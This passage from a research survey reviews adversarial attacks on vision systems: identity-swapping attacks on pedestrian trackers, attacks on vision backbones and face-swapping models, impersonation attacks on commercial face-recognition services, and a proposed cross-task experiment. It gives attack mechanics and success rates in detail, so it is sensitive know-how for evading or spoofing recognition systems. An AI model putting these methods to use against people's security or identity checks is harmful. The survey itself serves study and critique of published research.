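This pushes each person's embedding away from their own track and towards the other person's, which swaps the appearance costs in the two-track example. Lin and colleagues sum the loss over nine neighbouring locations because a person's detected centre can shift slightly.

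The second part shifts the detected centres. It suppresses the heat-map peak at each person's real centre and raises a new one in the next cell, about four pixels away, towards the tracker's predicted position for the other person. The false peak advances cell by cell over up to 60 rounds of optimisation. The attack also adjusts the size of each box to suit the other track. If the tracker still makes no error, the attack keeps the noise and continues in the next frame, up to 20 frames.

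The tests covered three pedestrian benchmarks. MOT20 is the most crowded, with about 150 people per frame, compared with about 21 in MOT17. The other target, ByteTrack, matches boxes only by position.

| Tracker | Dataset | Hiding the person | Hijacking | Tracklet-switch | Frames attacked by tracklet-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairMOT | 2DMOT15 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 4.3 |
| FairMOT | MOT17 | 82.8% | 79.2% | 91.0% | 4.7 |
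| FairMOT | MOT20 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 96.5% | 3.9 |
| ByteTrack | 2DMOT15 | 85.1% | 81.9% | 89.9% | 4.1 |
| ByteTrack | MOT17 | 70.4% | 67.5% | 91.1% | 4.2 |
| ByteTrack | MOT20 | 61.9% | 58.7% | 94.8% | 3.5 |

Lin and colleagues claim a success rate above 95% in their abstract, but this holds only for FairMOT on MOT20. They counted an attack as a success whenever the person's detections no longer joined the original track, so the rates include people who received a new number as well as people who swapped numbers with someone else. They attacked only people who had been visible for more than ten frames and whose box overlapped someone else's by more than a fifth of the area the two boxes covered together. In most scenes, about 80% of people met the overlap condition.

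ByteTrack has no embeddings, so Lin and colleagues attacked it by shifting centres alone. On MOT17, this had the same success rate as the full attack on FairMOT. The reported success rates cannot show that the weakness found in re-ID carries over to tracking, because an attack can reach them without targeting a learned similarity metric.

Tests that separated the two parts of the attack on FairMOT are more informative.

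| Dataset | Embeddings only, up to 5 and 20 frames | Centres only, up to 5 and 20 frames | Both, up to 5 and 20 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2DMOT15 | 67.1%, 92.8% | 61.1%, 93.2% | 70.5%, 93.3% |
| MOT17 | 38.5%, 81.2% | 51.1%, 90.0% | 63.4%, 91.0% |
| MOT20 | 50.8%, 84.8% | 64.6%, 94.0% | 75.1%, 96.5% |

Corrupting the embeddings alone often worked, but on the two larger datasets it took more frames than shifting the centres. Even this attack does not test the similarity metric in isolation, because FairMOT's two branches share most of one network and noise aimed at the embeddings may also have disturbed the boxes.

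In one pair that Lin and colleagues examined, the two people's appearance similarities to a track crossed over even in the clean video. The attack may therefore have succeeded partly because the network already gave overlapping people similar embeddings.

Once a swap happens, the tracker's updates preserve it. Each wrong match moves the stored position to the other person and mixes that person's embedding into the average. If the old average keeps a weight of 0.9 at each update, more than half of the average comes from the wrong person after seven wrong matches. In Lin and colleagues' example, an attack on two frames swapped two pedestrians' ID numbers for the rest of the video.

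### BankTweak: planting false embeddings

BankTweak attacks the feature bank without changing the boxes, which makes it a much cleaner test of the similarity metric. Shin and colleagues computed the embeddings with OSNet, a re-ID network that Subramanyam had also fooled with transferred attacks. The trackers they attacked first match detections to tracks by appearance, accepting only cosine distances of at most 0.2, and then match the remaining detections by how much the boxes overlap. A detection matched in either stage adds its embedding to the bank, so an embedding that resembles nothing in the bank can enter it as long as the box is in the right place.

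The attack takes five frames. Person A starts with number 1 and person B with number 2. X and Y are meaningless embeddings, far from those of both people.

| Attacked frame | What A's image resembles | What B's image resembles | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Boxes decide, so X enters bank 1 and Y enters bank 2 |
| 2 | B | Y | Y matches bank 2, and a false B enters bank 1 |
| 3 | X | A | X matches bank 1, and a false A enters bank 2 |
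| 4 | Y | B, unaltered | The numbers swap, and the real B enters bank 1 |
| 5 | A, unaltered | X | The numbers stay swapped, and the real A enters bank 2 |

In frame 4, A's image lies 0.9 from everything in bank 1 but only 0.07 from the Y in bank 2. B's image lies 0.02 from the real B in bank 2 and 0.07 from the false B in bank 1. The distances total 0.92 for the correct assignment and 0.14 for the swapped one, so the tracker swaps the two people. Changing one person's image is enough because the earlier frames have already made bank 1 a good match for B.

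The video is clean from frame 6, but bank 1 now holds an old embedding of A and a recent one of B, while bank 2 holds an old embedding of B and a recent one of A. People usually look most like they did a moment ago, so A matches bank 2 and B matches bank 1. Each match adds another recent embedding to the wrong bank. DeepSORT's IDF1 fell to 58.0 under the full attack, but only to 77.5 without the attack's last two frames.

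The next table shows IDF1 scores on MOT17 with the YOLOX detector and a perturbation budget of 4. Shin and colleagues excluded the attacked frames and fully relaxed the motion check.

| Tracker | No attack | F&F | BankTweak | Identity switches, without and with BankTweak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 79.8 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 173, 877 |
| StrongSORT | 75.4 | 74.3 | 61.8 | 111, 712 |
| MOTDT | 71.8 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 326, 937 |

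In the abstract of its published version, *BankTweak* (2025) claims an advantage of up to 11.8 times over earlier attacks. This figure matches the StrongSORT result, where BankTweak removed 13.6 points and F&F removed 1.15. On DeepSORT, the ratio is 2.8. The relaxed motion check also favours BankTweak, because it lets distant people swap ID numbers and weakens F&F. An operator who relaxes the check to stop hijacking therefore makes attacks on embeddings easier.

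The result also depends on the detector. With Faster R-CNN, the three trackers lost between 8.9 and 13.4 points of IDF1. With DETR, a transformer detector, DeepSORT lost 3.8 points, MOTDT lost 6.0 and StrongSORT only 0.8. Clean scores with DETR were low, between 52.4 and 54.6, so the attack probably had fewer correct identities to disturb. Shin and colleagues also tested BankTweak on MOT20 and reported the results in a supplement.

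"Persistent" has a narrow meaning in these tests. Shin and colleagues cut the videos into 30-frame segments and attacked frames 15 to 19, which left 11 clean frames after the attack, or less than half a second at 25 frames per second. The banks also had only 14 frames of history when the attack began. A longer-running track holds many views of the right person, and the tracker could use one of these to recover the identity when the person turns or the light changes. Measuring how often that happens would require longer videos.

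BankTweak would be harder to notice than attacks that fill the frame with false detections. During a BankTweak attack, the detector found 0.92 times as many objects as were present, close to the 0.93 in clean video. Daedalus raised this ratio to 7.18 and F&F raised it to about 3.1, increases that counting the boxes would reveal.

*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes BankTweak for requiring direct access to the system's internal features. This overstates the requirement, because Shin and colleagues add their noise to the video frame. The attacker still needs the weights of both the detector and the embedding network, as well as write access to the video. Shin and colleagues expect that the attack could transfer to an unknown embedding network mainly when the two people already look alike.

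### Siamese single-object trackers

Single-object trackers also rely on a learned similarity metric, but they have no identities to swap, so an attack succeeds when the tracker loses the object. A user draws a box around one object in the first frame, and the image inside the box becomes the template. In each later frame, a Siamese tracker passes the template and a larger search region through the same network, compares the results at every position, and moves the box to the position with the highest score.

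The template resembles a gallery with one entry, so corrupting it affects every later comparison. Lin and colleagues describe a one-shot attack that adds noise only to the template, although computing the noise requires the whole video. They also describe two attacks that must alter every frame. The "cooling-shrinking" attack trains a generator to hide the target in the search region. The IoU attack needs only the tracker's output box and gradually reduces that box's overlap with the original box.

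In *STA*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) repainted a three-dimensional model of a car instead of adding noise to finished video. The repainted car appears in both the template and the search region, so the attack has to make the car in one look different from the car in the other. They optimised the paint over many rendered distances, angles and lighting conditions and tested it in simulated 60-frame videos of the car crossing a bridge behind five columns.

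Their attack exploits a rule that makes Siamese trackers prefer positions near the centre of the search region:

$$s_{final} = (1-c)\,s + c\,w,$$

where $s$ is the similarity score, $c$ a fixed weight, and $w$ falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge. Suppose $c$ is 0.3, the car lies halfway out ($w = 0.5$) with a score of 0.8, and the background at the centre scores 0.1. The car wins by 0.71 to 0.37. If the attack lowers the scores to 0.1 and 0.05, the background wins by 0.335 to 0.22, although the car still has the higher similarity. The box then moves away from the car, which puts the car even farther from the centre in the next frame.

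The repainted car made SiamFC and DaSiamRPN lose track of it at the first column, while SiamVGG recovered after each column. In a view without columns, only DaSiamRPN failed. Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to DaSiamRPN's asymmetrical final layers, which let the attack cut the car's score from 0.99 to about 0.1.

They then tested each paint pattern on the other trackers. The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true boxes, in percent.

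| Tracker | Original car | Paint for SiamFC | Paint for SiamVGG | Paint for DaSiamRPN | Paint for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 82.8 | 17.4 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 10.3 |
| SiamVGG | 87.0 | 81.7 | 59.4 | 87.9 | 76.7 |
| DaSiamRPN | 59.0 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 13.7 | 14.7 |

No pattern noticeably affected the two trackers it was not built for; the largest loss was 5.3 points. Wu, Wang and colleagues say that a pattern built using all three trackers fooled every one, but SiamVGG still had an overlap of 76.7.

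An attack on one of these three trackers left the others almost unaffected, although all three performed the same task and shared the same basic design. In re-ID, by contrast, attacks built on one network often removed more than half of another's mAP. The results are not directly comparable, because the paint had to work from many angles while the re-ID noise was fitted to one fixed image, and the tracker transfer results come from one car. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that attacks transfer between all systems that compare embeddings.

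### Transformer trackers

Transformer trackers have replaced many Siamese designs. *Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (2024) notes that older attacks often do not apply directly, because they target class labels or box coordinates that newer trackers may not produce in the same form. The newer trackers are still vulnerable to attacks designed for their outputs. *TrackPGD* (2024) attacks the mask that outlines the object, and reports cutting the accuracy of MixFormerM, a single-object transformer tracker, by 75% and its average overlap by 97%. These results do not isolate the similarity metric, because the attack targets the mask.

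Some recent multi-object trackers represent each track as a vector, called a query, and have no separate embedding network. A transformer carries the query from frame to frame and updates it with information from each new image. The query holds both appearance and motion, and the network itself learns to associate objects across frames.

Bouzidi and colleagues designed two white-box attacks for these trackers. Query flooding creates convincing false tracks that use up the limited number of queries, so that the tracker drops real tracks. Memory corruption, which is closer to a metric attack, lowers the cosine similarity between a track's current state and its state in the previous frame, and shrinks the state vector towards zero.

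They tested five trackers with a budget of 8. The table gives HOTA averaged over the five.

| Attack | MOT17 | MOT20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| Hijacking | 53.5 | 54.3 |
| F&F | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Daedalus | 44.4 | 45.4 |
| Memory corruption | 44.8 | 47.8 |
| Query flooding | 41.9 | 42.0 |

Daedalus, which does not target queries, did slightly more damage on average than memory corruption. This contradicts Bouzidi and colleagues' conclusion that attacks designed for older trackers are ineffective here, although the conclusion holds for hijacking and F&F on some trackers. On MOTR, the oldest of the five trackers, HOTA on MOT17 was between 45.9 and 46.6 under every attack.

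Memory corruption was much more effective than Daedalus against MeMOTR, which keeps a long-term memory of each track. On MOT20 it lowered the tracker's HOTA from 69.6 to 37.7, while Daedalus lowered it only to 62.5. The similarity part of the attack caused most of the damage. When Bouzidi and colleagues removed that part in tests on MOT17, HOTA under attack rose from 41.6 to 51.8 for MeMOTR and from 48.0 to 61.6 for Samba, which scores 62.9 without an attack. These trackers thus seem to depend on a track's vector staying similar over time, even though they have no separate re-ID network.

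The error can also outlast the attack. In one example, query flooding altered a single frame and MeMOTR dropped every track. It did not begin new tracks until 15 frames later, even though the video was clean after the attack.

Computing the noise took about three seconds per frame on an RTX 3090 graphics card, too slow for live video. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the attack transferred only partially, and only between trackers based on the same design. They describe reliable transfer across different designs as an open problem.

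## Experiments on whether an attack built for one task works on another

One camera can supply images to a tracker, a re-ID search and a face check at the same time. An attacker who could corrupt all three with the same noise would not need to know which software the operator runs. Whether the same noise can work on all three depends largely on how the systems' networks are related.

| Relation between the two networks | Example | What could stop the attack |
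|---|---|---|
| Same weights | A tracker that contains a re-ID network | Different cropping or a different decision rule |
| Same pretrained backbone, trained further for each task | A re-ID model and a face model that both started from one public network | Weights that moved apart during the further training |
| Separate training | A re-ID network and an ArcFace model | Different responses to the same pixel changes |

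A backbone is a large network already trained on general images. Developers add a small final part, called a head, for their own task. According to the first-order analysis, noise transfers between networks to the extent that both respond to the same pixel changes. Networks with identical weights always respond the same way to the same input. Separately trained networks may still respond similarly because they learned similar features.

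### The same weights in two systems

Some trackers contain a re-ID network, such as the OSNet model in the trackers attacked with BankTweak. An attacker who can change the direction of an OSNet embedding in a re-ID search can also do so in one of these trackers, if both systems crop and resize the person's image the same way.

A tracker can assign the right identity even when a person's embedding is wrong. The trackers in the BankTweak tests accept an appearance match up to a cosine distance of 0.2, or an angle of 36.9 degrees. If noise turned a person's embedding 80 degrees away from everything in the feature bank, a re-ID search would probably rank other people first. The tracker would reject the appearance match, compare boxes instead, and usually give the person the same number as before, because the box has hardly moved. BankTweak needed a planned sequence of five frames to turn control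 of the embeddings into a lasting identity swap.

Developers also reuse weights when they leave a public backbone unchanged and train only the head. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, designed an attack for this situation that ignores the head. It looks for noise $\delta$ that minimises

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\ f(x)-\mu\big),$$

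where $f$ is the backbone and $\mu$ its average embedding over a set of images. Subtracting the average matters when a backbone's embeddings all point in a similar direction. If every embedding consists of a common part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it, two unrelated images have a cosine of about 0.9. Without the common part, their cosine is about 0.

The printed algorithm starts from the clean image, where the gradient is zero, so the code that produced the results presumably adds a random start or gets a nonzero gradient from rounding errors.

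Most of the tests used DINOv2, a family of public vision transformers that learned from unlabelled images. The attack changed each pixel by at most 8, and typically by about 2.6. In one test, the system had to find photographs of the same Oxford building by ranking embeddings, much as a re-ID system ranks people. Although the attack used no information about buildings or rankings, it lowered mAP on the easy split from 82.1 to 0.6 for the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2 to 7.4 for the largest, which has over a billion parameters.

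Pulfer and colleagues also compared this attack with attacks that target a particular head. The next table shows results for the smallest model with two heads, one that classifies the image and one that labels every pixel (segmentation).

| What the attack targets | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Embedding of the whole image | 7.9 | 19.2 |
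| Embeddings of its patches | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks on one head have a limited effect on other tasks, but only the attack on the segmentation head supports this. The attack on the classification head damaged segmentation almost as much as the attack on the whole-image embedding did.

The most damaging part of a backbone to attack also depends on the task. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked the embedding and the attention matrix of vision transformers. The attention matrix determines how strongly each patch draws on every other patch. When CLIP searched for the right caption for a photograph, attacking the embedding with a budget of 2 removed that caption from the top ten for 97.4% of images, compared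 with 74.8% for attacking attention. For segmentation with DINOv2, attacking attention did more damage. With a budget of 8, it reduced the overlap score from 0.420 to 0.008, while attacking the embedding reduced it to 0.026. Re-ID and face verification compare whole-image embeddings, so they probably resemble the caption search more than segmentation.

The head also affects how much an attack on the backbone degrades the output. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the image encoder of PaliGemma, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. The quality score for its captions fell from 131.4 to 16.4, but its accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 95.9% to 76.0%. Guessing would get about half of those questions right, so the model still had some usable information about the picture. An attack's success rate on one task therefore can't be assumed to hold for another,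 even when both tasks use a backbone with identical weights.

### From face recognition to face swapping

Face-swapping models put one person's face into a picture of someone else. Many contain a face recognition network that converts the source photograph into an identity embedding, which the model uses to draw the new face. A person could protect their photographs by adding noise that corrupts this embedding.

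Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space*, built such noise without using a face-swapping model. Their attack, AIR, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}\cos\big(f_i(x),\ f_i(r(x,v)+\delta)\big),$$

where $f_1$ to $f_8$ are ArcFace networks and $r$ relights the face according to the lighting values $v$. A further term penalises unnatural lighting. The budget for $\delta$ is about 5, but relighting can change pixels by more than that. The changes were not invisible: 72 participants gave 34.5% of the altered photographs one of the two worst ratings for visible flaws, compared with 7.4% of the originals.

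The tests used 1,000 source photographs and five face-swapping models. A separate ArcFace network ranked all the source photographs by similarity to each swapped face. The attack counted as successful if the true source did not rank first.

| Face-swapping model | Source not first, no attack | Source not first, attacked | Average rank of the source when attacked (0 = first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSwap | 0.7% | 69.9% | 82 |
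| MegaGAN | 1.6% | 79.6% | 96 |
| FaceShifter | 0.9% | 81.1% | 104 |
| Diffface | 0.9% | 90.2% | 190 |
| DiffSwap | 44.8% | 97.0% | 194 |

DiffSwap often failed without an attack, so its 97.0% overstates the effect of the noise. The Diffface baseline may be wrong, because its values match FaceShifter's on every measure except one. The average ranks indicate that the swapped faces kept some of the source's identity, since completely removing it would give an average rank of about 500.

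The identity encoders in the five models had different weights from the eight surrogates, so this was not strict reuse of a network. The attack had to transfer between face networks, as the attacks on face verification did, and then affect a system with another purpose. It apparently succeeded because both systems depend on a face embedding.

A comparison of surrogates supports this explanation. When Lyu and colleagues added face-swapping networks to the surrogates, the attack became weaker on all five targets, and its success rate on MegaGAN fell from 79.6% to 50.2%. They argue that face-swapping models differ more from one another than face recognition models do. If tracking is similar, a re-ID network may be a better surrogate than a complete tracker for attacking an unknown tracker's embeddings.

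They also measured the effect directly on other face recognition models. On CosFace, SphereFace and ElasticFace, noise built on ArcFace lowered the average cosine between a photograph and its attacked version from 1 to between 0.01 and 0.02, which means the embedding turned by about 89 degrees. They set no verification threshold, but the effect on verification can be estimated from this angle. If another photograph of the same person had a cosine of 0.7 with the original, a turn of 89 degrees in an unrelated direction would lower it to about 0.01, which is below almost any verification threshold.

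Such large turns are hard to reconcile with the face-swapping results, in which the swapped faces still resembled their source more than a stranger's face would. The attack may have changed the outputs of the swapping models' encoders less than those of the three recognition models, or the swapping models may get some identity information another way.

In the same experiments, AIR also changed the apparent identity in 48.8% of images from a model that edits features such as hair colour, compared with none without an attack. But that model returns an edited copy of the attacked photograph, so some of the noise may have survived and misled the network that judged the output. This is less likely with face swapping, because most of the output comes from the other person's picture. Lyu and colleagues say that JPEG compression, resizing and rotation hardly affected AIR. For MegaGAN, however, their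 scores with and without JPEG compression are identical on all five measures, which suggests a copying error.

### Networks descended from one backbone

Further training of a backbone for a new task is called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning leaves the original weights $W$ in place and learns a small correction, so that the layer uses

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Pulfer and colleagues use rank 8, so $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows. For a layer that maps 768 numbers to 768 numbers, $A$ and $B$ together contain 12,288 values, about 2% as many as $W$.

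Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three backbones for classification on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They used the original public weights to compute the adversarial noise, then tested it on the fine-tuned versions. The table gives classification accuracy under attack on ten kinds of object.

| Backbone | Attack | Not fine-tuned | Low-rank fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
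| DINOv2 | Embedding | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | Embedding | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | Embedding | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |
| DINOv2 | Classification head | 4.4% | 5.0% | 92.0% |
| MAE | Classification head | 5.9% | 6.1% | 77.1% |
| MSN | Classification head | 5.1% | 6.0% | 75.7% |

Low-rank fine-tuning gave almost no protection. Full fine-tuning stopped most of the attack on DINOv2, but attacks on the other two backbones may still have had a noticeable effect. The size of that effect is uncertain without the clean accuracy of the fine-tuned models.

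Fine-tuning only reduces what an attacker gains from the public backbone, so it does not defend against an attacker who has the final weights. In the first-order analysis, a small correction leaves the network's responses to pixel changes mostly intact, while full fine-tuning can alter them throughout the network.

These tests did not include re-ID or face models, but they suggest that noise computed from DINOv2's public weights would disrupt pedestrian rankings from a model that uses the backbone unchanged or with only low-rank corrections. Full fine-tuning may help less in re-ID than it did here. Market-1501 has only about 750 people for training, while ImageNet has more than a million images, so a re-ID model may stay closer to its backbone. CLIP-ReID would be a useful test case because an attacker can download the CLIP encoder it started from. ArcFace models usually learn from face images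 alone and have no general-purpose backbone to attack, but a face model that starts from DINOv2 does have one.

Attacks did not transfer reliably between different backbones. Pulfer and colleagues found that transfer was more common between models of different sizes trained with the same method, but it was still inconsistent. Silva and colleagues built noise on a transformer version of CLIP and tested it on three other models that match images with text. Noise that targeted the embedding knocked the correct caption out of first place for 99.3% of images on the original model, but for 2.9% to 6.6% on the other three. One of those three was a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, so sharing a training method was not enough for the attack to transfer.

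### Networks trained for different tasks

Separately trained networks provide the hardest test of cross-task transfer. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack*, tested it in both directions between object classification and re-ID. They trained a generator with two outputs: a noise pattern $N$ and a map $M$ that determines how strongly to apply the noise at each point. For one image, the loss is

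$$L = 1+\cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big) + \alpha\Big[\big(\|f(x)\|-\|f(x')\|\big)^2 + \|M\|_F\Big],$$

where $x' = x + N\odot M$. The cosine term turns the embedding away from its original direction. The other two terms, which have a very small weight $\alpha$, preserve the embedding's length and discourage noise across the whole image. The loss needs no class label and no second image, so the same method works on a classifier and on a re-ID network. Lu and colleagues limited the noise to 0.1 in the scaled units that a network receives, probably 5 or 6 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

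The classifier was a ResNet-18 that distinguished ten kinds of object. The re-ID model was a ResNet-50 for Market-1501.

| Target | Score | No attack | Noise built on the other task's model | Noise built on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ID model | mAP | 63.30 | 38.57 | 2.6 |
| Classifier | Accuracy | 93.96% | 43.11% | 11.1% |

Noise generated from the classifier did about 41% as much damage to the re-ID model as a white-box attack on that model. Noise generated from the re-ID model did about 61% as much damage to the classifier as a white-box attack on the classifier.

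Changing the task seems to have weakened the attack on the classifier no more than changing the architecture did. A generator built on the ResNet-18 classifier reduced the accuracy of two other classifiers, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet121, to 48.9% and 49.0%, although it reduced MobileNetV2's to 17.6%. Changing the task was more clearly a disadvantage when the target was a re-ID model. Noise built on the classifier removed 39% of the re-ID model's mAP, while noise that Lu and colleagues built on re-ID models removed between 48% and 98% when they changed the dataset, or both the dataset and the model. Those tests used different targets, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

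Lu and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size, so some of the damage may have come from making the images harder to read rather than from a weakness the two networks share. They also do not state whether the networks started from similar pretraining. Re-ID networks often start from ImageNet weights, and the ten object classes in the classification test come from ImageNet. Both networks also belong to the ResNet family. This one pair therefore gives only weak evidence about unrelated networks.

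They argue that the cross-task setting is impractical because an attacker always knows which task a real system performs. But some cameras feed several systems, and some attackers lack a good surrogate for the right task. For example, a person who wants to avoid a re-ID search could build the attack with a public classifier if no suitable re-ID model were available.

An earlier method was designed specifically for transfer between tasks. According to *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), ordinary attacks transfer poorly because they depend on correct labels and on the loss function of one task. The alternative is to attack a feature map, the grid of values that a layer computes from the image. For layer $k$, the attacker solves

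$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{sd}\big(f_k(x')\big),$$

where sd is the standard deviation of all the values in the map.

For example, suppose four neighbouring positions have the values 0, 0, 8 and 0, where the 8 marks the edge of a bag. Their standard deviation is 3.5. If the attack changes the values to 1, 2, 3 and 2, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 and the mark nearly disappears. If the attack reached its optimum, all the values would be equal, and no later layer could recover where anything was. In a comparison covering image classifiers and object detectors, the method worked better on middle layers than on shallow or deep ones.

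The later version, *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), argues that the attack always weakens an activation that is large for natural images, whatever task uses it. This plausibly explains why a classifier or detector would miss an object, but it applies less directly to a similarity score, which depends on how one embedding changes relative to another. Flattening one image's features should help with dodging, because it removes the details that make two pictures of a person alike, but it gives the attacker no way to aim at a chosen person. Flattening both images in a comparison might even make them more similar.

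### Adding a related task to the surrogate

An attacker who already has a face recognition model can add a model for a related task. *Sibling-Attack* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2023) used attribute recognition, which predicts features such as the shape of the eyes or nose. Its surrogate model has shared early layers followed by one branch for identity and one for attributes. The attack is only for impersonation and is designed to make the attacker's features resemble the target person's in both branches.

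Averaging the two losses can make the noise oscillate when their gradients conflict, so the attack alternates between the branches. Each round works as follows:

1. Take four small steps with the gradient of one branch, and keep the noise after each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the other branch for each of these four versions.
3. Update the noise with the latest of these gradients plus a small share of the earlier ones.

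The tests used 1,000 pairs of different people from each of two face collections. The budget was 40, eight times that of Bai and colleagues' re-ID attack, and the noise is visible. The table gives success rates on LFW against two research models and two commercial services. IR152, FaceNet and IRSE50 are face recognition models.

| What the noise was built on | IR50 | ResNet101 | Face++ | Microsoft |
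|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 76.5% | 79.3% | 43.4% | 13.1% |
| IR152 and FaceNet | 75.8% | 78.2% | 46.7% | 19.1% |
| IR152 and IRSE50 | 89.3% | 89.7% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Identity and attribute models, losses averaged | 80.9% | 92.2% | 69.8% | 37.2% |
| The same, with shared early layers | 97.6% | 96.8% | 77.4% | 45.4% |
| The same, with alternating branches | 98.3% | 98.4% | 95.5% | 51.2% |
| Full attack | 98.7% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 59.3% |

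The attribute task's own effect is less clear than the final figures suggest. Simply adding an attribute model worked worse than adding IRSE50 on IR50, about equally well on Microsoft's service, and better on the other two. Sharing layers and alternating between branches produced much of the remaining gain. Li and colleagues did not apply these techniques to two face recognition models, so part of the advantage may come from the optimisation rather than the attribute task.

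They compared several partner tasks in the shared-layer design. Averaged over IR50, ResNet101 and both face collections, the success rate was 95.2% with attributes, 76.7% with face parsing (labelling the regions of a face) and 71.0% with landmark detection (locating points such as the corners of the eyes). A second face recognition model gave 75.9%. That is a weak baseline, because the scores match those for IR152 with FaceNet, a pair that was no better than IR152 alone on these targets. With IRSE50 as the second model, the average is 90.5%, so the gain from attributes is about 5 points rather than 19. Landmarks did worse than either pair of recognition models, so a partner task does not necessarily help just because it also uses faces.

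Noise from the two-branch surrogate also changed an attribute model's predictions 6% to 9% more than noise from an attribute model alone did. These percentages compare the total change in prediction scores, not how many attributes the model got wrong.

None of these tests used the attribute model alone to attack face recognition, so they don't measure how well noise transfers from one task to the other. They do indicate that a second task can supply gradients that the first lacks.

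### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have built noise on a re-ID, face verification or tracking model and measured its effect on the other two tasks. In the closest existing work, Lu and colleagues included re-ID but no faces, Lyu and colleagues included faces but no re-ID, and Shin and colleagues attacked a re-ID network inside trackers but did not test the same images in a re-ID search.

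A direct experiment would need video in which one change to a frame reaches all three systems. Standard re-ID images are too small for this. In a picture 128 pixels high, a standing person's face is about 16 pixels high, while many face networks take inputs of 112 by 112. For the face to fill that input without enlargement, the person would have to be roughly 900 pixels tall. The researcher would add noise to the full frame, let each system crop and resize its own region, and keep the noise within the same limit throughout.

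For each task, the experiment should include at least three kinds of network pair: two networks with identical weights, two that share a backbone but are fully fine-tuned for each task, and two trained separately on separate data. The first pair could use OSNet in a re-ID search and in a tracker. The researcher would then build noise on every network and test it on all the others. Each task would need several networks, because transfer within re-ID and within face recognition already varies greatly between pairs.

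The controls matter as much as the attacks.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | Damage from poorer image quality |
| Noise built for one person and added to another | Damage that does not depend on the person in the image |
| Attack on an unseen model for the same task | Blaming the change of task for the effect of a change of model |
| True boxes in place of detected ones | Tracking errors caused by the detector |
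| SORT, which uses no embeddings | Tracking errors caused by changes in position |

Pulfer and colleagues express the strength of an attack as a share of the damage done by an attack made for the target task. For cross-task tests, the score under random noise is a better starting point than the clean score:

$$T = \frac{s_{random}-s_{cross}}{s_{random}-s_{white}}.$$

Here $s_{cross}$ is the score under noise from another task's model and $s_{white}$ is the score under a white-box attack. For Lu and colleagues' re-ID result, $T$ would be 31% if random noise had reduced the mAP from 63.30 to 55. If it had reduced the mAP to 40, $T$ would be only 4%, and nearly all the apparent transfer would have been ordinary image damage.

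The researcher should also record the angle by which each embedding turns. An attack may move a tracker's embedding without changing an identity number, and recording both would let the researcher tell whether the noise failed to transfer or the box matching corrected the error. For face verification, the researcher should set the threshold in advance at a stated false accept rate and report dodging and impersonation separately. For tracking, the video should run for several minutes after the attack, and the researcher should calculate IDF1 only on clean frames.

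Frames from one video are too alike to count as independent tests, so the sample size should be the number of people or pairs. With 1,000 independent face pairs, a measured success rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

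## Physical trials with clothing, face patches and movement

A physical attack has to work even though the camera records it differently each time. If a person 1.7 metres tall fills a re-ID image 128 pixels high, each pixel covers 1.3 centimetres of body, so finer printed detail disappears. Cloth folds, the light changes, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and the camera blurs, resizes and compresses the picture. Faint noise with a budget of 5 or 8 would rarely survive these changes. Physical attacks therefore use patterns that anyone can see, often disguised as decoration, or exploit movement instead of appearance.

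### Optimising over many views

The usual way to make a pattern survive is Expectation Over Transformation (EOT). Instead of fitting the pattern to one photograph, the attacker simulates many views of it and optimises the average result. For impersonation, the problem is

$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[D\big(f(t(x,p)),\ f(g)\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $x$ the wearer, $g$ the guide image, and $t$ a random combination of distance, angle, lighting and blur. Dodging again maximises the distance instead.

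A pattern that works well on average can still fail from some angles. Suppose a system accepts squared distances below 1.1. One pattern gives 0.4 from the front and 1.6 from the side, while another gives 1.0 from both. Both average 1.0, but the first fails from the side. Yang and colleagues therefore simulate difficult views more often, with a probability proportional to $e^{J}$, where $J$ is the loss in that view. For the first pattern, the side view would be simulated 3.3 times as often as the front view. In their tests, this raised success rates by at most 2.3 percentage points.

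An attacker does not have to simulate every variation in a scene. Wiyatno and Xu's *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* (2019) tested which variations mattered for posters that distract a tracker. Reducing the variety of backgrounds, people or lighting hardly changed the result in simulation. A wider range of lighting or camera positions slowed the optimisation, and halving the poster's size made the attack fail.

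### Patterned clothing against re-ID

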